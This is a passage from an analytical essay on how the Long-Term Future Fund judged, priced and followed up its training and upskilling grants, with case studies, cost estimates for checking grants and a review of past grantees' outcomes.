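A funder can average over short and long forecasts. With equal weight on 3 and 15 years, the example grant is worth $18,000 after costs, and it stops being worthwhile only if the funder is more than 80% sure of the 3-year case. So short forecasts alone don't rule out training grants, at least on these numbers. They do mean that the grant has to make a bigger difference to the recipient's chances, and they favour people who can start contributing within weeks.

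These estimates depend heavily on when the work is done, however. Research done early in a small field may be worth more than the same research done later, when many others could do it. If each year's work is worth 20% less than the previous year's, 15 years of using the training are worth only 4.8 times the first year, and the grant loses about $3,000 even in the long case. A shorter horizon also makes it less likely that one recipient's success will pay for the other grants. To pay for all 30 of the LTFF's narrow training grants, one successful recipient would have to do work worth about $54,000 a year for 15 years, or $271,000 a year for three.

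Funders can already check much of this claim for the older grants. Anyone who finished studying in early 2023 and found a job that year has had about three years to use their skills. A funder could find out now what they produced in that time, whatever happens to AI research in 2027.

### One summary, rewritten

The LTFF's $50,000 grant for six months of "collaboration with researchers and self-study" might be restated as a claim that could fail, as below. The start date, the choice of interpretability and all the targets are invented and do not describe how the actual recipient did.

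> The recipient will study interpretability full-time from 1 April to 30 September 2023. By the last day, they will have reproduced the main result of a paper named in the application, and a researcher with no stake in the grant will have run their code. By 30 September 2024, they will have a research job, a place in a mentored programme or an offer of a doctorate in technical AI safety. The fund puts the chance of this at 40% with the grant and 30% without it. By 30 September 2026, at least one outside research group will have used their work. If they decide by the end of 2023 that they are unsuited to the field, the fund will record that as a separate result, not as a placement.

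This version is longer than the original but would still fit in a paragraph of a payout report. Each date matches one of the later steps in the chain, so a missed date would show roughly which step failed. If a recipient reproduced the paper but found no job, that would raise doubts about demand for the skill, while getting a job without reproducing the paper would raise doubts about whether the studying mattered.

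If 40% of recipients find placements with a grant and 30% would have found them without one, three quarters of the placements would have happened anyway, and a fund that claimed credit for all of them would overstate its effect fourfold. One person's result can't show whether the 40% estimate was accurate, but the results of thirty grants with the same estimate could. If the estimate is right, those grants should produce about 12 placements, and the chance of six or fewer is less than 2%. Checking the 30% is harder because it requires knowing what happens to similar people who don't get the money.

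Anyone who makes a claim like this risks being publicly wrong, but people in the field already take that risk on much harder questions. Lifland and Kokotajlo deliberately filled their scenario with concrete, falsifiable predictions about the future of AI, which let them later measure how far off they had been.

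## How applications are judged, and whether training excuses a weak project

LTFF managers had little time to judge each upskilling application. The fund received roughly 16 applications a week between March 2022 and March 2023. In mid-2023 it had nine managers, five of them guests, and it had historically asked each for at least five hours a week. At five hours each, they could have spent an average of just under three hours on each application.

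### From application to score

The chair assigned each application to one manager, who became its principal investigator. In 2019 the managers had decided a whole round through a mixture of independent votes and discussion. By 2023, according to Bergal's *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, only one manager looked at most applications, with the chair providing a second check. Bergal, who was chair, found this hard when the summary of an applicant came from a manager whose judgment Bergal trusted less. Bergal couldn't tell how far to rely on the summary and felt compelled to read the full application.

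The eligibility rules required all applicants to give basic evidence of skill. Applicants who wanted time to develop skills also had to show a strong interest in a priority area, through experience, credentials or an application that showed familiarity with the field. Neither requirement covered what the applicant should be able to do by the end of the grant.

Managers then checked what they could. In *Select examples of adverse selection in longtermist grantmaking* (2023), Zhang, posting as Linch, described an academic whose proposal sounded promising but came from a field that none of the managers knew. Zhang asked around until a respected scientist in a neighbouring field could comment, and learned that the supposedly new line of research was common. In other cases Zhang consulted another funder or looked into rumours about an applicant's honesty. Such checks suit research proposals, because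 an expert can judge whether an idea is new. It is less clear who, other than people who already know the applicant, could judge whether six months of study will make someone a good researcher.

The investigator scored the application from −5 to +5, and other managers could add their own scores. The fund made the grant if the average was above a threshold, which the Long-Term Future Fund put at 2.9 in August 2023. In principle, a score of zero meant the grant would do as much good as burning the money, and a negative score meant it would do harm. The scores were precise only near the threshold, because managers were mainly deciding whether an application would pass. A score of 4.5 therefore wasn't a careful prediction that a grant would do more good than one that scored 3.5.

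Because scores are averaged, one enthusiastic manager can get a grant approved. If the investigator gives a 5 and two colleagues each give 1.5, the average is 2.67, which would have passed in early 2023. Zhang and colleagues describe a $99,330 grant for websites and other shared infrastructure for AI safety. The investigator strongly supported it, and it passed in a vote even though two other managers who examined it in detail weren't convinced that it met the bar. Zhang explained that the fund generally leaned towards making a grant when one manager was very excited and the others were more neutral, because one person's strong excitement seemed a better sign of a hit than mild agreement among them all.

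Managers rarely made explicit cost-benefit estimates. One guessed in 2023 that the fund made them for 5–20% of grants. Managers could instead estimate the value of a whole class of grants, such as those to independent researchers, and then apply rough rules to each case. They could also compare an application with the weakest grant still worth making. If that breakeven grant cost $25,000 and the new applicant wanted $50,000, the manager would ask whether two more breakeven grants would do more good. This method lets a manager rank two learners without stating how much either would learn.

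### Paying 70% of an industry salary

The manager calculated the stipend separately, by estimating what the applicant would earn for similar work in industry where they planned to live and taking 70% of that. Applicants who had asked for about that amount usually got what they asked for. Otherwise the manager considered adjusting the requested amount, more often down than up. The chair and the director of EA Funds reviewed the result. Managers commonly used the 70% guideline for new grantees who had not yet proved themselves, but it wasn't a fixed policy. One guest manager thought the fund probably wouldn't pay 70% to someone who could earn $300,000, and might pay the full amount or more to someone who could earn only $50,000.

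The discount was meant to save money and to deter what Parikh called "grifters", people attracted by an income with little supervision. Habryka thought self-employed people should generally get 20–40% more than employees, because they pay for their own health insurance, payroll taxes and administration. On that basis, someone who leaves a $100,000 job for a $70,000 stipend takes an effective pay cut of 42–50%, compared with a nominal 30%.

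But the discount only deters people who could earn more elsewhere. An applicant with a job offer of $150,000 gives up $45,000 a year by accepting a stipend of $105,000, and will probably do that only out of conviction. An applicant who couldn't get such a job gives up much less, and may be better off on the grant. The rule works badly if the manager overestimates what the applicant could earn, which is easy to do with a beginner. "Similar work in industry" is also hard to define for someone who plans to study, since few companies pay people just to learn.

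The fund fairly regularly offered applicants less than they had asked for, so that a grant near the threshold would be cheap enough to approve. But applicants with other options often found a 20% cut unattractive. Whether a learner got funded could therefore depend on the grant's cost, even if that cost had nothing to do with how much they would learn.

### What it would mean to protect a project

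Funders often have good reasons to pay for a project they don't much like, so the charge that training protects weak projects needs a strict definition. A project is protected if all of these are true:

- Judged only by the work it would produce, it would fall below the funding bar.
- The fund pays for it anyway because the applicant will learn from it.
- Nobody examines the claim about learning, for example by asking what skill the project teaches, whether there is a better way to learn it, or what the applicant would have learned without the money.

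Without the last condition, the definition would wrongly include most teaching. A student's first experiments are usually worth little as science, but a university is right to pay for them if someone has thought about what the student will learn from them. A funder goes wrong when it excuses a poor project as training without asking whether the training is good.

Nobody can tell from an LTFF score alone whether training made up for a weak project. Suppose the bar is 2.5 and a manager thinks the research alone deserves 1.5, but adds 1.2 for what the applicant will learn and records 2.7. Someone who later reads the score won't see the 1.2 or know whether the manager had a particular reason for adding it. Only a written explanation could show that, and none of the 30 narrowly defined training grants from 2022–23 has a published one.

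### Four grants from 2022–23

Four of the longer write-ups from that period contain enough reasoning for a partial test. None of them concerns a pure upskilling grant, so they mainly show how managers weighed applicants against projects.

In February 2022 the fund granted $200,000 for three software engineers to spend four months building Manifold Markets, a website where people bet play money on future events. It was Zhang's first substantive investigation for the fund. Zhang supported the grant mainly because three engineers of roughly Google's standard would work on effective altruist projects instead of, at best, earning money to donate, and because they would form the kind of cohesive software team that the community mostly lacked. Zhang found these reasons decisive, so the grant didn't depend on a case for play-money prediction markets.

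This supports part of the charge, because a $200,000 project was funded without the manager needing to believe in its purpose. But Zhang hadn't concluded that the project was weak, and had heard very good things from early users. Zhang's argument also relied on skills the engineers already had, not on training them. By June 2023, Zhang was more confused about the grant's value. The team had performed as well as expected or somewhat better, but $200,000 had become a much bigger sacrifice because there was less money for such projects.

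In 2023 the fund approved $220,000 for Alexander Turner to spend a year on alignment research, on Habryka's recommendation. Turner worked partly on shard theory, an account of how AI systems acquire values during training. Habryka disagreed "pretty strongly" with the direction of most of Turner's alignment research, but thought the fund's grants to Turner were probably among its best in recent years. He thought Turner's earlier work was good and had produced more insight than he expected from an approach he often thought would be fruitless. He also considered it especially important to reward work that showed he had been at least partly wrong.

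Turner's grant doesn't support the charge that training excuses a weak project. Habryka doubted the direction, but he relied on existing research that other people could read, rather than arguing that Turner would learn something from a year of unpromising work.

Thomas Larsen examined the other two projects directly. Joseph Bloom had asked for $50,000 to continue studying decision transformers, AI models that choose actions to reach a given reward. Bloom had already found some of the internal circuits that one such model used in a simple environment. Larsen thought this was a useful first step on a topic that mattered for safety and that few people were working on. A reference also placed Bloom among the top three participants in a technical training programme. Larsen cited Bloom's ability and motivation, but the case for the grant didn't depend on Bloom learning anything.

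The last of the four grants was $167,480 for a four-person team to extend a paper called *Discovering Latent Knowledge*. The paper describes a way to find a pattern inside an AI model that is supposed to track whether a statement is true, which might help catch a model that lies. Larsen asked whether the project would help with alignment if it succeeded, and how likely this team was to succeed. He expected it to improve monitoring slightly at most, because the method would stop working if developers trained a model against it. He thought the team's two best ideas were reasonable to try, but not "amazing". No one on the team had an established research record, but they had done decent work in MATS and had strong references.

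Larsen said he was generally enthusiastic about teams "trying their hand at alignment research", and that he wanted to give this one a chance and see how it did. That sounds a little like a training argument, but he said this after a fairly critical assessment of the project, and he expected most of the benefit to come from the team studying its results and finding better ideas.

### Grants where learning was the point

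A later write-up comes closer to showing that training can excuse a weak project. When the LTFF considered paying $40,680 of tuition for a master's student, some managers were sceptical of the student's proposed technical research. Zhang and colleagues explain that the managers didn't consider these doubts critical for a grant meant to build skills and a career. If their reasoning had ended there, this would be a good example of the training rationale protecting a weak project.

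The managers compared the student with MATS graduates who were only just strong enough to get a grant. They judged the student to be more self-motivated than the median graduate and better at finding research directions independently. A master's degree would offer more social support than independent research, and would help with a later doctorate or policy job. But the student might get less mentoring on alignment, and the managers weren't sure that master's degrees were worth funding in general. They gave little weight to the doubts about the research, but they did examine the case for training.

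The fund also published write-ups of three pure upskilling grants in 2019, when it made few enough grants to explain almost all of them. In the Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019) report, one applicant had a fairly specific plan for $10,000. The plan included joining a reading group, starting a public index of safety papers, working through textbooks and coding well-known learning algorithms from scratch. Habryka didn't discuss whether these were good ways to learn. He had received generally positive reviews of the applicant but hadn't had time to look into them in detail. He was comfortable with less checking because the grant was the smallest of the round and seemed unlikely to do much harm.

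EA Funds published the other two in August 2019. Alex Zhu based his case for the $23,000 grant on the applicant. Zhu disclosed that the applicant was living with him at the time, and Habryka added his own opinion to compensate. Habryka gave weight to the applicant's results in mathematical olympiads, which he considered one of the best available predictors of progress on the core problems of AI safety. Neither manager discussed how the applicant would learn programming, neuroscience and game theory in a year.

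The remaining grant paid $10,000 to an undergraduate who wanted to learn machine learning by replicating papers and building systems. Habryka based his recommendation on a paper the student had co-written, which he thought was probably the second most important piece of writing on alignment in the previous 12 months. He expected the grant to help the student produce more research like it, but he didn't explain how practical machine learning skills would help with such conceptual work.

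| Grant | Manager's view of the project | Main reason for the grant | Did a manager examine the learning claim? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Manifold, $200,000 | Promising, but its purpose wasn't decisive | Able engineers and a strong team | No learning claim |
| Turner, $220,000 | Doubted the direction | Quality of past research | No learning claim |
| Bloom, $50,000 | Useful | The project and its first result | No learning claim |
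| Latent knowledge team, $167,480 | Reasonable but limited | The project, references and giving a team a chance | No explicit learning claim |
| Master's tuition, $40,680 | Some doubted the research | Skills and career | Yes, by comparison with MATS graduates |
| Study before a doctorate, $10,000 | No main project | Time to learn about safety | Hardly |
| Various technical skills, $23,000 | Projects still undecided | Ability and past work | Hardly |
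| Learning machine learning, $10,000 | No main project | An earlier paper | Hardly |

None of the eight clearly meets the whole definition. The 2019 grants involved hardly any project for training to excuse. Instead, the managers gave vague or untested learning plans little scrutiny because they thought well of the applicants. That is a different weakness from excusing a bad project because it provides training, and perhaps a more common one.

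The August 2023 post on marginal grants contains better evidence for the charge. In it, Zhang describes a type of application near the funding bar. A student or recent graduate of a highly selective university asks for money to do research that the managers don't find very compelling, to take an introductory safety course, or to read until they have a detailed view of which risks are most pressing. The applicant is above average but not exceptional. Zhang thought that, without further evidence for or against the person, the median application of this type would have been just above the bar before November 2022.

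If the median was just above the bar, slightly more than half of such applications would have passed, including some for research that the managers found uncompelling. Zhang also said that signs of dedication, exceptional talent or a better record would help an application, and that signs of dishonesty or recklessness would hurt it. These factors all concern the applicant rather than what the applicant would learn. Zhang's description fits the definition of protection better than any of the eight grants does, but it covers a type of application in a few sentences and may have left out questions that managers asked in real cases.

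### What happened when money got tighter

The LTFF was fairly generous before 2022. Bergal, Habryka and colleagues report in *Long-Term Future Fund December 2021 grant recommendations* that it accepted 54% of applications in the second half of 2021, not counting those it rejected without a full evaluation. The threshold for fund managers' scores was 2.0 until November 2022, then 2.5 until July 2023, and 2.9 that August. The first increase would have ruled out an estimated 28% of the grants made earlier in 2022, assuming that managers' scores meant the same thing throughout. In the summer of 2023 the fund also put on hold roughly the bottom 40% of the grants that had passed. The bar peaked around September 2023 and had returned to about its early 2023 level by the time Zhang and colleagues wrote their report in 2024.

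Zhang estimates that the median beginner with an uncompelling proposal was just above the bar until it rose in November 2022, then a bit below it, and would have fallen well short of a bar of 2.9. So the protection that training gave weak projects probably depended a lot on how much money the fund had. Training grants weren't necessarily affected more than others, since many research proposals must also have scored between 2.0 and 2.5 for the higher bar to exclude so many of the fund's earlier grants.

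The published grants give a mixed answer. Applying the narrow rule for training to periods with different thresholds produces these shares:

| Period | Threshold | Published grants | Narrow training grants | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| June to October 2022 | 2.0 | 93 | 12 | 13% |
| November 2022 to April 2023 | 2.5 | 97 | 18 | 19% |
| May 2023 to March 2024 | 2.5, rising to at least 2.9, then falling | About 128 | 11 | 9% |

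Training grants didn't become rarer after the first increase, but their share fell by about half in the period when money was tightest. A drop that large would happen by chance about one time in 30. The higher bar may have affected training grants more than others, or applicants may have learned to describe their plans differently or gone to other funders. Nobody outside the fund can tell these causes apart without seeing the rejected applications.

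The Long-Term Future Fund's managers published invented grant examples for donors, which suggest that cost mattered as well as purpose. In August 2023 the fund would have paid $7,500 for a physics doctoral student to spend four months moving into AI safety, even if it had only $1 million for the next six months. It would have funded a $75,000 master's degree in conflict and security only if it had about $10 million for that period. If a training grant is small enough, even a modest chance of producing a safety researcher can be as good a use of money as a good research project.

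In November 2023 Parikh listed ten more invented cases, based on some of the most promising applications that the fund had recently turned down for lack of money. One was a software engineer with seven years' experience who wanted $50,000 for a six-month career change. The plan included interpretability experiments on a Go-playing AI, technical courses and preparation for job interviews. It was more detailed than the training plans in most of the public summaries, but it still fell just short of the bar. When the fund had more money and the bar dropped again, Zhang and colleagues told donors to think of the same list, unchanged, as grants that the fund would narrowly accept.

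None of the nine later borderline cases in the Long-Term Future Fund's *The grant decision boundary* is a pure upskilling grant. Two would pay for doctoral research, and the others are mostly research or policy projects whose applicants already have publications or similar achievements. Perhaps fewer people were asking the fund to pay for study by then, or their applications were no longer close to the bar.

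### Betting on the person

Managers can defend their focus on applicants by arguing that a beginner's first proposal is a poor guide to their later work. Beginners choose a project before they know the field well, and often change it once they do. Their intelligence, persistence and willingness to take criticism are likely to matter for longer. On this view the project is practice, so its weakness is not a good reason to reject someone who learns well.

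Turner's first grant is a good example for the argument that training can excuse a weak project. In 2019 Habryka recommended $30,000 for Turner, then a doctoral student, to work on how to limit an AI system's side effects. Habryka thought this line of research was very unlikely to make much progress on the core problems of alignment, but he was impressed by how Turner worked. Turner had read and publicly reviewed many mathematics textbooks, asked for feedback early, and started on open problems before finishing the usual background reading. Four years later, Habryka thought Turner had produced more insight than he had expected.

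One success can't show that managers usually judge people well, especially since Habryka wrote about Turner again partly because the earlier grants had gone well. Habryka had also relied on more than his impression of Turner. He said he probably wouldn't have recommended the 2019 grant, or at least not such a large one, if researchers he trusted hadn't been excited about the work itself.

The managers sometimes backed experienced people in the same way. In August 2019 Habryka recommended $30,000 for research on how companies and states might respond to risks from AI. He wasn't excited about the project, but he trusted the applicant's sense of what was worth working on and encouraged them to follow it. Managers would overlook doubts about a project even when the applicant didn't need training, which makes it less likely that they were using training as a special excuse. It also means many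 of their decisions depended on how well they could judge people.

Rebecca Kagan, a former LTFF manager, doubted this. Replying to Bergal's reflections, Kagan wrote that managers leaned heavily on personal networks and other people's impressions. As a result, Kagan said, applicants the managers already knew of were much more likely to get funding, and managers were less likely to spot promising people from outside effective altruism and related communities. Kagan thought full-time managers with more support could do better. If Kagan is right, the defence is weakest for the beginners it is meant to help. Unlike established researchers, who have papers that a stranger can read, beginners may have little except the opinion of someone the manager happens to know.

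Some projects are better practice than others, even if the person is the better predictor. Habryka applied this idea in the same August 2019 round to AI Safety Camp, a training programme where new researchers work on projects in teams. The camp asked for $41,000 for 25 to 30 participants, or about $1,500 each. He worried most that they wouldn't get enough mentoring and feedback. The teams at an earlier camp had all produced something, but as far as he could tell no alignment researcher had commented on it, and he considered feedback on research directions one of the most important things for newcomers. He recommended the grant but said he wouldn't fund another camp without looking into it much more closely. The write-up of the $23,000 grant from the same round doesn't mention who would give the recipient feedback during a year of solo study.

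## What funders check while a grant runs and when people reapply

Once the LTFF had approved a grant, it learned how the work was going mainly from the recipient. Parikh described the arrangements in 2024, during a public argument about a grant for a video game. Every recipient signed an agreement covering the grant's purpose, the records they had to keep, what they couldn't spend the money on and when the fund could take it back. They sent a progress report every six months, which helped managers judge later applications from the same person. The fund was also trying out office hours, when recipients could call about anything, and some used the calls to report on their progress and get feedback.

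American tax rules for private foundations, which weren't written for funds like the LTFF, require less frequent reports than the LTFF asked for. A foundation that supports individuals can satisfy the IRS's *Advance approval of private foundation grants* with one progress report a year, as long as it also keeps records and investigates when a report doesn't arrive. The reports have to establish whether recipients "performed the activities the grants are intended to finance". An upskilling grant finances studying, so a recipient can meet that standard without learning anything useful.

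Six months is also a long time between reports for grants this short. The first report on a three-month grant would be due three months after the money ran out, and the first on a six-month grant would be due just as it ended. These reports can inform the next decision about the person, but they come too late to help them change course during the grant. BlueDot's weekly updates are better suited to helping them do so.

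A good report can still be detailed. The Long-Term Future Fund (2024) summarized one for donors, written by the master's student whose tuition it paid. The student had spent more time on coursework and research instead of part-time jobs, had produced several new publications, and had got into four of six doctoral programmes. They were also graduating in March instead of June, so they wouldn't need the whole grant. The report covers both whether the grant freed up time and whether a placement followed, although a strong student might have got into some of those programmes anyway. It probably isn't typical, since a student with less to show would have written a thinner report, and the managers would have had less reason to publish it.

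Reading grantees' reports also takes staff time. Linch, calebp and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)*, wrote that the fund made about 250 grants a year with the equivalent of 1.5 full-time staff. (Linch and calebp are Zhang's and Parikh's forum names.) If a full-time year is 1,800 hours, two hours of follow-up per grant would have taken nearly a fifth of the staff's time, and they also had to review the applications they rejected. When the Long-Term Future Fund advertised for a full-time chair, it admitted that it never seemed to have enough time to give regular, detailed feedback.

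### When the fund would take money back

The LTFF's agreements often allowed it to reclaim money if progress was unsatisfactory. Parikh was nervous about using this power unless both sides had agreed at the start what satisfactory progress meant, and was much more comfortable reclaiming money that someone had spent on a different purpose.

This seems reasonable, because people living on a stipend have usually spent it on rent and food, and a funder that demanded it back after six disappointing months would deter applicants without savings. Without an agreed definition, the fund would also be deciding after the fact what the recipient had promised. American rules on private foundations' grants to organisations make a similar distinction. Under the IRS's *Violations of expenditure responsibility requirements*, a foundation should take reasonable steps to recover money that a grantee diverts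 to another use, but a grantee that departs from the original budget while keeping to the purpose of the grant hasn't diverted anything.

Still, the fund wrote the agreements, so it could have included a definition. In its *Sample Terms and Conditions*, the Gates Foundation asks grantees who haven't made meaningful progress to explain why and say how they will get back on track, and it lets them change their targets only with written approval. Parikh was discussing concrete criteria with several applicants in 2024, but thought agreeing on them could easily double the time needed to evaluate an application.

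Checking for misuse is a weak test of a training grant, because grantees who study will almost always pass. In the 2024 discussion, a commenter suggested a minimum standard of effort, under which someone who received $100,000 for a project should have put in roughly 0.4 to 0.5 of a working year. If they delivered neither the product nor the hours, the commenter said, the fund should treat the money as misused. Parikh thought this made sense.

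An hours test would suit upskilling grants better than most other grants, since it checks whether the money bought time. But it depends on recipients reporting their hours honestly, and it might not catch many people. Parikh's impression was that recipients tended to be overworked compared with people in similar jobs, even when their projects failed. If so, most disappointing training grants would pass the test, because the recipients studied hard but without the results funders hoped for.

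To their credit, some recipients offer money back without being asked. In the 2023 question session, a reader asked whether people could return money if, for example, they got hired while upskilling, and how often they did. Zhang replied that they could and that it "sometimes happens", and left the figures to a colleague, but none followed. Parikh said in 2024 that recipients often got in touch about returning money or using it differently when they felt they had underperformed or wanted to stop early. Relying on recipients to come forward works best when something obvious happens, like a job offer, because a person who is learning slowly on their own may not know whether they are underperforming.

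### Waiting until people reapply

In 2019 a reader asked whether the LTFF had a plan for following up on its grants, and what success would look like for each one. Habryka didn't say what success would look like, but he said he would like to do follow-ups. The managers were short of time, though, and solid follow-up needed continuous engagement, which would take too much of it. He had wondered about employing someone half-time to keep in touch with recipients and help with research and write-ups, but hadn't thought it through. For the time being, he planned to look in detail at how past grants had gone when recipients reapplied. He expected many of them to do so, and thought he would do a better job of evaluating the grants when a real decision depended on it.

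If the managers couldn't follow up on a few dozen grants a year when the fund was still small, they were unlikely to be able to follow up on the few hundred a year they were making by 2023.

Habryka was right that reapplication is a good time to check, because the manager has a reason to read the old report closely and the applicant has a reason to answer questions. Managers said they were happy to renew grants for people who had made strong progress and for whom independent work was still the best option. Turner's repeated grants and the composite case of the computer scientist whose earlier upskilling grant had brought no "substantial results" are both examples of the system working.

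Reviewing progress when people reapply works better for research grants than for training grants. A good independent researcher may need new funding every year, but an upskilling grant is supposed to end with the recipient getting a job, so the people it helped most have little reason to reapply. People who gave up on the field don't reapply either. Others get their next grant from a different funder, which may never see the progress reports from the first grant.

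The fund's grants look worse than they were if it never hears from people who got jobs, and better if it never hears from those who left. The invented figures below show how this could happen with 100 recipients, half of whom learned enough to do useful work in the field.

| What the recipient did next | Recipients | Grants that worked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Got a job, programme place or doctorate | 30 | 24 |
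| Left the field | 35 | 7 |
| Got money from another funder | 10 | 6 |
| Reapplied to the same fund | 25 | 13 |

A manager who carefully reviewed all 25 reapplications would conclude that 52% of the grants had worked, which is close to the true figure of 50% only because the two biases happen to cancel out. The manager's figure can change even if the grants are equally good. Suppose employers cut back on hiring, and 15 of the 30 people who would have found places reapply instead, including 12 whose grants worked. The manager would then see 25 successes among 40 reapplicants, or 62.5%. If money is plentiful and 15 of the people who would have left reapply, including 3 whose grants worked, the figure would instead be 40%.

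The LTFF went from plentiful money to a serious shortage within about a year, so managers couldn't safely compare reapplications from 2022 with those from 2023. Some people who expect a bad review may not reapply at all. Even an honest request for a second period of study is hard to interpret, because the person may be halfway through a long but sensible plan or may have failed to find a job.

The managers could also learn about outcomes informally. AI safety is a small field and most of them worked in it, so they would probably have noticed if a former recipient joined a well-known research team or wrote a good paper. They were much less likely to hear about someone who quietly went back to software engineering. Informal news therefore covers some of the unreported successes but few of the unreported failures, and could leave managers with too high an opinion of their training grants.

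The LTFF closed in August 2026, so nobody can reapply to it. Its managers transferred almost all open applications to Lightcone Commons where applicants had given permission. In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, Parikh attributed the fund's track record mostly to particular people's judgment. Some of what those people learned from reapplications will carry over, because Habryka runs Lightcone Commons and Parikh advises the Transformative AI Fund. The new fund also plans to tell outsiders more, and EA Funds promised quarterly public reports that include an assessment of impact, with the first due before the end of 2026. EA Funds listed "tracking outcomes" among a fund's advantages over an individual donor. To track the outcomes of training grants, the new fund will need to contact people who have no reason to contact it.

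### A video game that never appeared

In July 2022 the LTFF gave $100,000 to a small company to develop and market a video game about the stop button problem. The problem is that an AI system pursuing a goal has a reason to prevent people from switching it off. Almost two years later, someone browsing the public grants database searched online for the game and found no mention of it apart from the fund's own entry. The company had released one game, a city-building simulator, in 2020 and had since abandoned it.

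Habryka, the main evaluator of the grant, agreed that the developer didn't seem to have done much with it. He called the grant bad in retrospect, though he said something might still come out of it. He also defended taking that kind of risk, arguing that most early-stage projects produce nothing and that $100,000 would pay a competent software engineer's market salary for only about two to five months. Parikh believed that the developer had put in the promised hours, but didn't think a similar application would meet the fund's bar in 2024.

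One critic argued that if a fund expects most of its grants to fail, nothing can count as a mistake and the fund can't learn. Another commenter made the more useful point that it is hard to predict whether a game will become popular, but whether it gets made at all shouldn't be much of a gamble. This commenter found it easier to excuse career changes, or research that came to nothing, as part of hits-based giving. So a funder can accept that many of the games it funds will be unpopular and still worry if several are never made.

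A finished game would have been easy to verify, but its effect would still have been open to argument. Zhang and Habryka, two managers of the same fund, disagreed about how much good had come from a very successful game in which the player is an AI that makes paperclips. It had more than 450,000 players in its first 11 days. Zhang, who was sceptical of such games, knew of nobody who had started working on AI safety because of it. Habryka knew several people who had discovered safety ideas through it, and guessed that it had been worth more than $100,000.

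Suppose the LTFF had instead paid the same developer $100,000 to learn game design. The IRS's *IRC Section 4945(g) Individual Grants* lists improving a person's "capacity, skill, or talent" as an acceptable aim of a foundation's grant, alongside producing a report or similar product. An outsider searching online two years later would have found the same abandoned city-builder and no new game, but they couldn't have called the grant a failure, because nobody had promised a game. The developer could have said, perhaps truthfully, that they had learned a great deal from prototypes they never released. A better game several years later would be some evidence of learning, though the developer had already shown that they could make and sell a game.

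The outsider probably wouldn't have published anything about such a grant, either. They had picked the video game because it involved a company rather than an individual, a choice one commenter praised. They said they had found many other cases, some worse, including people who needed a lot of money to change careers, but didn't describe any in detail. That restraint is right, since publicly investigating a beginner's $15,000 grant could hurt the person badly for little benefit. But because training grants go to individuals, they mostly don't get the outside scrutiny that exposed the missing game. They are also anonymous more often than other grants, and outsiders can't look up anonymous grants at all. A funder that pays for learning therefore needs to do more of its own checking than one that pays for a product.

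### What checking costs

The critic of the video game thought donors expected analysis as rigorous as that of GiveWell, which evaluates global health charities. Habryka told donors not to expect that level of rigor from anyone funding work on the long-term future. Zhang pointed out that GiveWell's average grant was over $5 million, compared with about $40,000 at the LTFF, so the LTFF could hardly spend the same effort on each grant.

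Commenters suggested smaller budgets. One thought it reasonable to spend 2–8% of the LTFF's money on evaluation, but doubted that funders would like it. Another calculated that 2% of $1 million a year would be $60,000 over three years, enough for a competent outsider to spend four to six months reviewing the grants. The LTFF was spending much more than $1 million a year by then. Two percent of the $12.16 million that Bergal and colleagues reported for 2022–23 would have been about $243,000, or $744 per grant, and 8% would have been almost $3,000 per grant.

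Small grants would bring in far less, since the same percentages of a $5,000 grant are $100 and $400. Suppose the recipient takes two hours to write a six-month report and a manager takes half an hour to read and answer it. If the recipient's time is worth $40 an hour and the manager's is worth $100, the report costs $130, or 2.6% of the grant. For a closer check, the manager might spend five hours going through the recipient's work, interviewing them and calling a reference, while the recipient spends three hours preparing. That would cost $620, or 12.4% of the grant.

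| Check | Cost | Smallest grant on a 2% budget | Smallest grant on an 8% budget |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Written report | $130 | $6,500 | $1,625 |
| Closer check | $620 | $31,000 | $7,750 |

At these assumed prices, the 8% budget covers a written report on a $5,000 grant, but the 2% budget falls slightly short. For the median narrow training grant, about $17,600, only the 8% budget covers a closer check.

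A fixed percentage is a crude rule, though, because the main use of a report is to improve later decisions, and the next request may be much bigger than the first. Suppose one in four recipients reapplies for $27,000, the report changes the decision in a tenth of those cases, and each changed decision avoids wasting half the money. The expected saving is 0.25 × 0.10 × $13,500, or about $338, which is more than twice the cost of the report. The size of the original grant doesn't affect this calculation, so even a report on a $1,000 grant is worth having if at least one recipient in ten is likely to reapply for $27,000, provided a manager reads it.

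Routine closer checks of small grants cost more than they are worth unless the recipient is likely to ask for more money. The cutoff is somewhere between about $8,000 and $31,000, depending on the evaluation budget. For grants below the cutoff, Habryka's policy of waiting for a reapplication is a sensible way to decide about individuals, but a poor way to find out whether small training grants work in general. A fund could find that out by closely checking a random sample. Checking one in five small grants would cost an average of $124 per grant, about as much as getting a written report from everyone.

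A commenter proposed an even cheaper system. The fund would automatically email recipients a form showing their original application and asking how well they had met its aims, and someone would audit a random sample of the answers. Another commenter doubted that recipients would assess themselves honestly and preferred outside reviewers, even if the reviewers only noted which projects showed any evidence of having happened.

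The cost of checking a training grant would depend largely on the original plan. Longterm Wiki (2026), a site that copies the fund's database, lists a grant of $3,138 from April 2023 for three months of part-time study in biosecurity. The summary names an online course in modelling infectious diseases and a challenge run by the University of Chicago, and the grant included time for writing project reports. A manager could ask for proof that the person finished the course and a copy of the challenge entry, and check both in ten minutes, for about $17. If the summary had been only "to upskill in biosecurity", the manager would first have had to work out what to ask for.

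## What is known about what recipients went on to do

At least one outsider has tried a cheap check of many LTFF grants at once. In 2021 Nuño Sempere, in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, looked into the fund's grants from November 2018 and April 2019, whose recipients had had at least two years to produce something. He searched for each of them on Google and on two online forums where people in the field post their work. He contacted hardly anyone, because he wanted 80% of the value of an evaluation for 20% of the time. These were his ratings:

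| Outcome | Grants | Money |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |
| Total | 23 | $803,650 |

Eleven of the 23 grants, or 48%, did at least as well as expected. But the result depends a lot on the six grants that Sempere could find very little about. Those six were larger on average (about $48,000, compared with $30,000 for the others).

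| Assumption about the six grants | Successful grants | Share of money |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All of them failed | 11 of 23 (48%) | 41% |
| Leave them out | 11 of 17 (65%) | 63% |
| All of them succeeded | 17 of 23 (74%) | 76% |

Sempere also left out five grants, worth $195,000, because of a perceived conflict of interest. Including them widens the range further, to between 11 of 28 (39%) and 22 of 28 (79%). At first he was inclined to treat a lack of information as a sign of failure, but after following up on some of the grants, he found that a few recipients had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find. The lowest figures are therefore probably too pessimistic, though he had no evidence that all six grants had gone well.

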